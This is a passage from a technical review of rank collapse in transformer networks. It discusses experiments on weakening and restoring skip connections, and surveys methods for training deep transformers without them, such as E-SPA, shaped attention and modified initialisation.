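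The collapsed networks had adapted to their weak skip connections. When Hofmann and Mäder lowered λ to 0.02 in healthy networks without further training, the loss jumped to between 24 and 59 nats. Training brought it down to the frequency level but no further.

### Why extra loss terms failed

The obvious remedy is to add a loss term that rewards diverse tokens. Hofmann and Mäder compared two such terms, both based on Q = √(centred stable rank − 1), which is zero when all deviations from the mean token lie along one line. The gradient of the penalty, 1 − Q²/(d − 1), fades as Q approaches zero, but the gradient of the hinge, max(0, s₀ − Q), where s₀ is the healthy value of Q, does not.

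The hinge's gradient was typically 9% as large as that of the ordinary loss, compared with 0.3% for the penalty. Neither term repaired the collapse, and neither did a third term based on the cosines between tokens. Versions with more weight or without the usual limit on gradient size also failed. None of the 122 treated copies recovered its rank.

Measuring the gradients layer by layer revealed the reason. The table shows typical gradient sizes for the query, key and value weights of the 12-layer networks.

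| Gradient | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, healthy network | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary loss, collapsed network | 0.00000001 | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed network | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

Nearly all of the ordinary gradient in the collapsed networks went to the value weights. In 17 of the 18 networks, the query and key weights received less than 10⁻⁶ in every layer, compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy networks. This matches the prediction Noci and colleagues made for random networks, although these networks were trained.

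Adam can't fully compensate for gradients this small. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical gradient size plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁸. A gradient with norm 10⁻⁶ spread over a layer's 32,768 query and key weights is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per weight, which is smaller than that constant.

The hinge had the opposite problem, because it acted strongly near the input, where tokens still differed, and hardly at all near the output, where the collapse finished. After treatment, the centred stable rank was 8–9 in the first layer but only 1.6–2.7 in the middle layer, because the later layers averaged away the differences between tokens that the hinge had restored.

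### Restoring the skip connection

Raising λ gradually back to 1 restored the rank in all 18 networks. When Hofmann and Mäder instead set λ to 1 immediately, the gradient of the query and key weights rose at least ten-million-fold in a typical network before any weights had changed. In most networks the rank was still low at that point, so the recovery came from the learning that followed.

Collapsed networks recovered only at a much higher skip strength (λ) than the one at which they had collapsed. Collapse set in at a λ of 0.02–0.03, but when λ was gradually raised again, the rank recovered at 0.25–1.00 in the 12-layer networks and at 1.00 in the 24-layer ones. This dependence on the direction of change is called hysteresis. At λ = 0.1, for example, networks that had not yet collapsed stayed healthy, but many that had collapsed did not recover.

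A gradual return also takes time, which could exaggerate the difference, so Hofmann and Mäder switched λ directly to fixed values. Seven of 18 networks recovered at 0.1, 16 of 18 at 0.3, and all eight tested at 0.6. The hysteresis is therefore real, but the recovery points in the gradual runs are higher than the skip strength needed for a prompt repair.

Waiting made recovery less likely. The table combines both rounds and shows how many networks recovered after a switch to λ = 0.3.

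| Extra steps at λ = 0.02 before the switch | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| 500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 1,500 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The 12-layer networks that recovered took longer to do so after longer delays. Hofmann and Mäder did not determine what changes during the delay, though attention entropy stayed the same. A stronger skip connection can overcome at least some delay, since gradually restoring the connection led every 24-layer network to recover, even though λ took about 1,500 steps to reach 1.

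Recovering the rank did not fully bring performance back. All 42 networks that regained their rank after the skip connection was restored still ended with a loss 0.21–0.56 nats above that of healthy networks at the same step. The median gap of 0.44 nats corresponds to a perplexity about 55% higher. Lost training time may explain part of the gap.

### Networks that recover without treatment

Low rank can be temporary. Of 26 healthy networks in the same study, 24 fell below the collapse threshold within the first 160 training steps and then recovered without help. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, describe a similar phase in small transformers that learn algorithmic tasks. While the loss is stuck on a plateau, the vectors of different tokens become nearly parallel and the model's outputs tend to be repetitive. The model makes progress in learning where to attend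 before its performance suddenly improves, and intervening on attention changes the length of the plateau. They also found repetition and near-parallel tokens early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

Hofmann and Mäder also caused a temporary loss of rank in eight healthy 24-layer networks with λ = 1 by multiplying the learning rate by 16 or 32 for 200 steps. The rank fell below the threshold within ten steps, but the query and key weights still received a far larger gradient than in the networks with weak skip connections. After the 16-fold increase, all eight networks regained their rank without treatment. After the 32-fold increase, none did within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising.

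These networks may not have collapsed in the standard sense, since a low centred stable rank doesn't rule out large differences between tokens. A substantial query and key gradient suggests that the tokens still differed.

If recovery depends on whether the gradient reaches the query and key weights, the size of that gradient should predict which networks will recover and how fast. Hofmann and Mäder also tested this in the experiment, recording their predictions before each test. Among networks collapsed by a weak skip connection, those with larger gradients tended to recover faster after a switch to λ = 0.3, with a rank correlation of −0.67. A threshold on the gradient correctly predicted 8 of 10 outcomes at λ = 0.1, one short of their target.

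After the learning-rate increase, the same threshold was right for all eight networks at the 16-fold rate but for only three of eight at the 32-fold rate. Among the eight that recovered, gradient size had almost no correlation with recovery time (−0.10). The simpler measure of how far the loss was above that of a healthy network had a correlation of 0.79, and it had matched the gradient in the first test. Gradient size helps explain why one kind of collapse persists, but it doesn't predict recovery better than the loss does. The networks that regained their rank ended with losses 0.86–1.04 nats higher than their untreated controls, a larger gap than after the skip connection was restored.

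All of these networks were small and trained on a single stream of text. The lasting collapse also had only one cause, a skip connection far weaker than in any standard model. Hofmann and Mäder tried to cause collapse with strong weight decay or large initial weights in 24 further runs with λ = 1, but none collapsed. The 48-layer post-norm models of Wang and colleagues collapsed and stayed collapsed with ordinary skip connections, but the repair experiments didn't test that case. An added loss term might work there, particularly if it acts before the gradients vanish, as the variance penalty in *KiteNorm* does.

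## Building deep models that work without skip connections

Skip connections add almost no computation, and restoring them repaired every collapsed network in Hofmann and Mäder's experiments. Researchers still try to remove them, mainly because they may keep networks from making full use of their depth. In *Cutting the Skip*, Ji, Martens and colleagues (2025) argue that deep networks should build more abstract features layer by layer, but skip connections keep feeding early information into later layers. They cite earlier findings that image networks with skip connections behave like ensembles of shallower networks, and that many deep layers of trained language models contribute little. The path-length test of Dong and colleagues gave similar evidence.

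Removing skip connections also tests the theory of collapse. If networks without them fail because their tokens become identical, keeping the tokens distinct by other means should make those networks trainable.

### Evidence that skip connections do harm

The strongest claim of harm comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, a paper at the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR. They weakened the skip connections gradually with depth, so that layer l of L had the skip strength

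λ_l = 1 − (1 − λ_min) · l/L.

With λ_min = 0.6, the product of the 12 factors is 0.047, so the input reaches the last layer at about 5% of its original weight. This weighting was applied to a masked autoencoder, a model that learns from images by filling in hidden parts, and the model's features were tested on ImageNet.

| Test | Ordinary skip connections | Weakened skip connections |
|---|---|---|
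| Label of the nearest neighbours | 27.4% | 63.9% |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 67.8% | 72.7% |
| Whole network retrained on labels | 83.6% | 82.9% |

The features improved greatly, but the advantage disappeared when the whole network was fine-tuned. The model with weakened skip connections also had extra connections from its encoder to its decoder, which could explain some of the gain. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of each change in an image generator. Adding the encoder-decoder connections lowered the FID, an error score for generated images, from 17.2 to 16.5, and weakening the skip connections lowered it further to 11.8.

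Better features also tended to have a lower effective rank, which fits the earlier observation that an image classifier can benefit when its patches become more alike. All of these models kept some form of skip connection, so the results support weakening the connections in some image models rather than removing them.

### Choosing the cosines in advance

He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, were the first to train deep transformers with neither skip connections nor normalisation. They started with orthogonal value and output matrices, so that only the mixing matrices affect the angles between tokens. If S₀ holds the dot products of the starting tokens, the dot products after l layers are

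S_l = (M_l ⋯ M₁) S₀ (M_l ⋯ M₁)ᵀ.

Setting every M to the identity matrix would preserve the tokens perfectly. But softmax approaches the identity only when the scores are extreme, and the query and key weights then receive almost no gradient. A method called Value-SkipInit avoids this by replacing M with

αI + βM,

where α starts at 1, β starts at 0, and both are learned. He and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a skip connection around the attention weights, so they use it only as a baseline.

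Their main methods choose the cosines between tokens first and work backwards to the mixing matrices. Any valid matrix of cosines S_l can be written as G_l G_lᵀ, where G_l is lower triangular. If each layer uses

M_l = G_l G_{l−1}⁻¹,

neighbouring factors cancel in the product, and tokens that start perpendicular have exactly the cosines in S_l after layer l. There are two versions:

- **U-SPA** gives every pair of tokens the same cosine, which rises with depth to 0.8.
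- **E-SPA** gives tokens i and j the cosine e^(−γ|i−j|), where γ falls with depth to 0.005. In the last layer, neighbouring tokens have a cosine of 0.995, and tokens 500 positions apart have one of 0.08.

The cosines between tokens have to rise from layer to layer, because lowering them would require negative attention weights. These methods therefore let the tokens align but control how much. For 512 tokens, E-SPA ends at a token alignment of 0.50.

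With two tokens, raising their cosine from 0 to 0.6 and then to 0.8 takes the matrices

M₁ = [[1, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] and M₂ = [[1, 0], [0.35, 0.75]].

The second row of their product is (0.8, 0.6), so the second token still has length 1 and its cosine with the first is 0.8. A deep network can take much smaller steps. Raising the cosine from 0.78 to 0.80 requires a second row of about (0.05, 0.96), which leaves the token almost unchanged.

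The rows of these matrices don't sum to one, so softmax cannot produce them directly. Bobby He and colleagues multiply each row of the softmax output by a fixed factor, which also keeps the tokens at length 1. They set the query weights to zero at the start and add a fixed bias to the scores, so that softmax initially returns the desired weights. As the query weights grow during training, attention begins to depend on the input.

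A standard 36-block language model without skip connections stayed at a training loss of about 7.5, even with normalisation. Models using any of the three new methods trained without normalisation. With the same modified activation function, the losses were 2.79 for E-SPA, 2.99 for U-SPA and 3.26 for Value-SkipInit. Models with skip connections still learned faster, and a 32-block E-SPA model needed about five times as many steps to match them.

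Deeper E-SPA models had higher losses early in training, but the 72-block model eventually did better than the 36-block one. After 100,000 steps, models with 36, 72 and 108 blocks had losses of 3.12, 3.25 and 3.42, respectively. After a million steps, their losses were 2.20, 2.11 and 2.21. Rank collapse explains why the unmodified network could not train, but preventing collapse at the start of training did not restore normal training speed.

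### Shaped attention

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, recovered the lost speed with shaped attention, which replaces the mixing matrix with

αI + βM − γC.

C is the matrix softmax produces when all scores are zero, so under a causal mask its third row is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The query weights again start at zero, so M initially equals C, and with α = β = γ = 1 the whole expression is the identity.

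If training changes the third row of M to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the third row of the shaped matrix becomes (0.27, −0.03, 0.77). The third token then keeps most of its own content and takes some from the first token. The second token gets a negative weight, which shaped attention allows but softmax does not.

Shaped attention alone did not close the gap in training speed. He and Hofmann found that restricting how far the value and output matrices could move from their initial values sped up training. Fixing almost all of these matrices at the identity worked even better. In an 18-block model, the loss was 1.178 with fixed matrices and 1.194 with trainable ones.

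With identity matrices, however, the output of attention is

(αI + βM − γC)X = αX + (βM − γC)X.

The term αX is a skip connection of strength α, even though the block diagram no longer shows one. Here X is the normalised input, and each head learns its own α. He and Hofmann similarly explain that their attention replaces the skip connection by preserving the signal between blocks.

Removing the skip connection around the feed-forward layer was harder, and training slowed considerably when the attention and feed-forward layers ran in sequence. Running them side by side and adding their outputs solved this. The αX term then bypasses the feed-forward layer too.

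The table compares these blocks in BERT models trained for 24 hours on one graphics card. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests.

| Block | Separate skip connections | Parameters | Relative speed | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | Both | 120 million | 1.00 | 78.9 ± 0.7 |
| Simplified, in sequence | Feed-forward only | 101 million | 1.09 | 78.4 ± 0.8 |
| Simplified, side by side | None | 101 million | 1.16 | 78.3 ± 0.4 |

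In language models with 72 blocks, the simplified models learned about as much per step as the standard model, while Value-SkipInit learned more slowly than it did with 18 blocks. Removing normalisation as well caused numerical failures during fine-tuning. The models had 100–300 million parameters, so the savings may not hold for much larger ones.

### Removing the mean from attention

Shaped attention combines an identity term with the removal of uniform attention. Nait Saada and colleagues studied the removal on its own, as a remedy for the spectral gap. Their modified mixing matrix is

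M⊥ = M − 11ᵀ/N.

In the two-token example, this gives

[[0.75, 0.25], [0.25, 0.75]] − [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] = [[0.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25]].

M⊥ maps the tokens (8, 0) and (0, 8) to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Ordinary attention, M, maps them to (6, 2) and (2, 6), which are the same distance apart as the M⊥ outputs. In general, M⊥X equals M(X − 1γ), where γ is the mean token. Subtracting the mean removes what the tokens share but does not enlarge their differences. With only two tokens, the result has rank one because each new token is the negative of the other.

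Subtracting the shared pattern leaves many different patterns in long sequences. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that for perpendicular input tokens, the stable rank of XXᵀ then grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of falling to 1. This holds after any fixed number of layers if the mixing matrices are random and independent. In their simulations, the rank still fell with depth, but more slowly than without the subtraction. Removing other unusually large singular values by hand gave little further improvement. They tested only untrained networks, but they cite earlier work in which the same subtraction improved image segmentation.

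The method has a weakness at ordinary initial weights, where attention is almost uniform. M⊥ is then almost zero, so the layer passes on very little. A skip connection can carry the tokens past such a layer, or normalisation can magnify what remains.

Giorlandino and Goldt propose the same subtraction under the name gain-controlled attention and combine it with normalisation. Their equations for long sequences and post-norm lead to a simple update for the token alignment τ:

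τ′ = λ²τ/(λ² + σ_v²(1 − τ)Y).

As before, λ is the skip strength, σ_v is the scale of the value weights, and Y is the sum of squared attention weights in a row. For any nonzero λ, τ′ is at most τ, so attention no longer increases the alignment between tokens. Feed-forward layers can still increase it, which is the reason for the earlier advice to initialize them at the edge of chaos.

If both λ and Y are zero, the formula becomes 0/0 because the layer's output vanishes. Giorlandino and Goldt's theoretical curves for this method use skip connections of strength 1, so they don't show that removing the mean can replace skip connections. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer BERT-style networks with gain-controlled attention successfully trained on TinyStories in conditions where networks with ordinary attention failed to train.

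In a text generator, subtracting 1/N from every entry of the attention matrix M would also leak information from later tokens into earlier ones. Such a model has to subtract the causal matrix C instead, as shaped attention does. But the first token attends only to itself, so the first row of M − C is always zero. Without an identity term or a skip connection, the first layer would erase all of the first token's content.

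### Changing only the initial weights

The method of Ji and colleagues (ICLR 2026) leaves the attention formula unchanged. It starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. For an early layer, the Jacobian contains a product of the derivatives of all later layers. A skip connection changes the derivative of an attention layer with respect to its input from K to K + I, where I is the identity matrix.

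The argument depends on the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A layer with a large condition number passes on some changes far more strongly than others, which slows training. With the attention weights held fixed, the condition number of K is the condition number of M times that of W_V W_O, the product of the value and output matrices.

Their argument connects to rank collapse because nearly uniform attention is bad for both training and token diversity. The two-token matrix with weights 0.75 and 0.25 has singular values 1 and 0.5, so its condition number is 2. Each such matrix halves the difference between the tokens, so the product of twelve has a condition number of 4,096. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the condition number after twelve layers is only 1.27.

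Ji and colleagues improve both factors through the initial weights. They make W_V W_O a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, whose condition number is 1, and set

W_Q W_Kᵀ = αZ + βI,

where Z is random. The βI term raises each token's score for itself, which brings M closer to the identity. For random tokens of 768 entries and a single head, their values of α = 2 and β = 0.6 give an average score of 16.6 for the token itself. Its scores for other tokens average zero, with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

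With attention this sharp, the query and key weights would receive very little gradient, the same problem that led He and colleagues to reject identity attention. But the actual models have several heads with 64 entries per head, so each head can match the formula only approximately. This may leave attention soft enough to train.

The theory assumes that the condition number of the whole Jacobian is no worse than that of its worst block. This is not always true, and Ji and colleagues did not check it in their networks. Adding I to K also doesn't always improve the conditioning. For example, if K = −I, then K + I is zero.

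They tested the method by training ViT-Base, a 12-layer vision transformer, on ImageNet with two optimisers. AdamW is the usual choice, and SOAP also uses information about the curvature of the loss.

| Model | Accuracy with AdamW | Accuracy with SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 80.3% | 80.1% |
| Without, ordinary initial weights | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| Without, new initial weights | 78.1% | 80.8% |

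The new weights raised accuracy with both optimisers, but the model without skip connections matched the standard one only with SOAP. For a fair comparison, Ji and colleagues turned off a regularisation method that needs skip connections. Turning it off may have lowered the standard model's score.

They also trained smaller vision transformers on unlabelled images and tested the features on segmentation, which labels each part of an image and therefore needs distinct tokens. With AdamW and features from several layers, removing the skip connections raised the scores on three datasets from 61.6 to 65.4, 26.7 to 28.0 and 26.0 to 26.3. With SOAP, removing them lowered all three scores by 0.8–1.8 points after the same 300 epochs, although an earlier checkpoint without skip connections had beaten the standard model.

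The gains were larger for finding the main object in an image. With AdamW, the score on one dataset rose from 32.3 to 53.5, and a 9-layer model without skip connections reached 34.8. These results support the idea that networks without skip connections use their depth better, but only for vision transformers of up to 12 layers.

### Carrying attention scores between layers

The attention scores that layers inherit in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* are another route between layers. The method keeps them in a matrix H, updated by

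H_l = α′H_{l−1} + (1 − α′)Q_l K_lᵀ/√d_QK, with M_l = softmax(H_l),

where Q_l and K_l hold the queries and keys. This is a kind of skip connection for attention scores, but it does not carry the tokens' content. It can stop attention from becoming more even as the tokens align, but each layer still replaces every token with an average. In the earlier example with tokens (1, a) and (1, −a), keeping the first layer's weights slowed the collapse but did not stop it.

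The inherited scores also fade. With α′ = 0.5, the first layer's scores make up only 0.02% of H at layer 12.

The paper reports the accuracy of small vision transformers described as having no skip connections, on CIFAR-100.

| Layers | Ordinary attention | Hopfield-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 17.2% | 49.9% |
| 12 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

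The new attention improved results in models with up to eight layers, but both 12-layer models performed at chance. The gain of nine percentage points with one layer is suspicious. A single layer has no earlier scores to carry forward, so the hidden state only multiplies its scores by 1 − α′, which hardly explains a gain that large.

A measurement of untrained networks raises the same doubt. After one layer, the relative measure was 0.88 with Hopfield-based attention and 0.49 with ordinary attention. Smaller scores should make the tokens more alike, not less. But the method has a second setting, α, which adds the layer's input to its output, and the paper labels this measurement α = 0.5. An ordinary skip connection may therefore account for much of the apparent protection against rank collapse.

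In the complete GPT-2 Small model with skip connections, the method lowered perplexity from 22.9 to 20.7. It can therefore be useful alongside skip connections, but the results don't show that it can replace them.

### Are skip connections necessary?

The results of He and colleagues and Ji and colleagues show that a deep transformer can train without a separate path around its layers. But both methods start with mixing matrices in which each token keeps most of its own content. Such a matrix has roughly the form

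(1 − ε)I + εP,

where P averages over tokens and ε is small. The first term does the work of a skip connection, with a strength of (1 − ε)/ε relative to the mixing. At ε = 0.05, this is 19.

Deeper networks have to mix tokens less in each layer, just as they need stronger skip connections. If P is uniform and the value matrices preserve lengths, the differences between tokens shrink by a factor of 1 − ε per layer. At ε = 0.05, 54% of the original difference remains after 12 layers but only 5% after 60. Keeping more than a third of it after 60 layers requires an ε of about 1/60.

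Unlike a standard transformer, E-SPA and the networks of Ji and colleagues send every signal through every value matrix and feed-forward layer, with no shorter paths around them. Shaped attention with identity value matrices keeps those shorter paths, and it was the only one of these designs to match the training speed of standard language models with an ordinary optimiser. E-SPA needed about five times as many steps, and the vision transformers needed SOAP to match the standard model. Skip connections are therefore not necessary to prevent collapse, but they make training easier in ways that token similarity alone does not explain.
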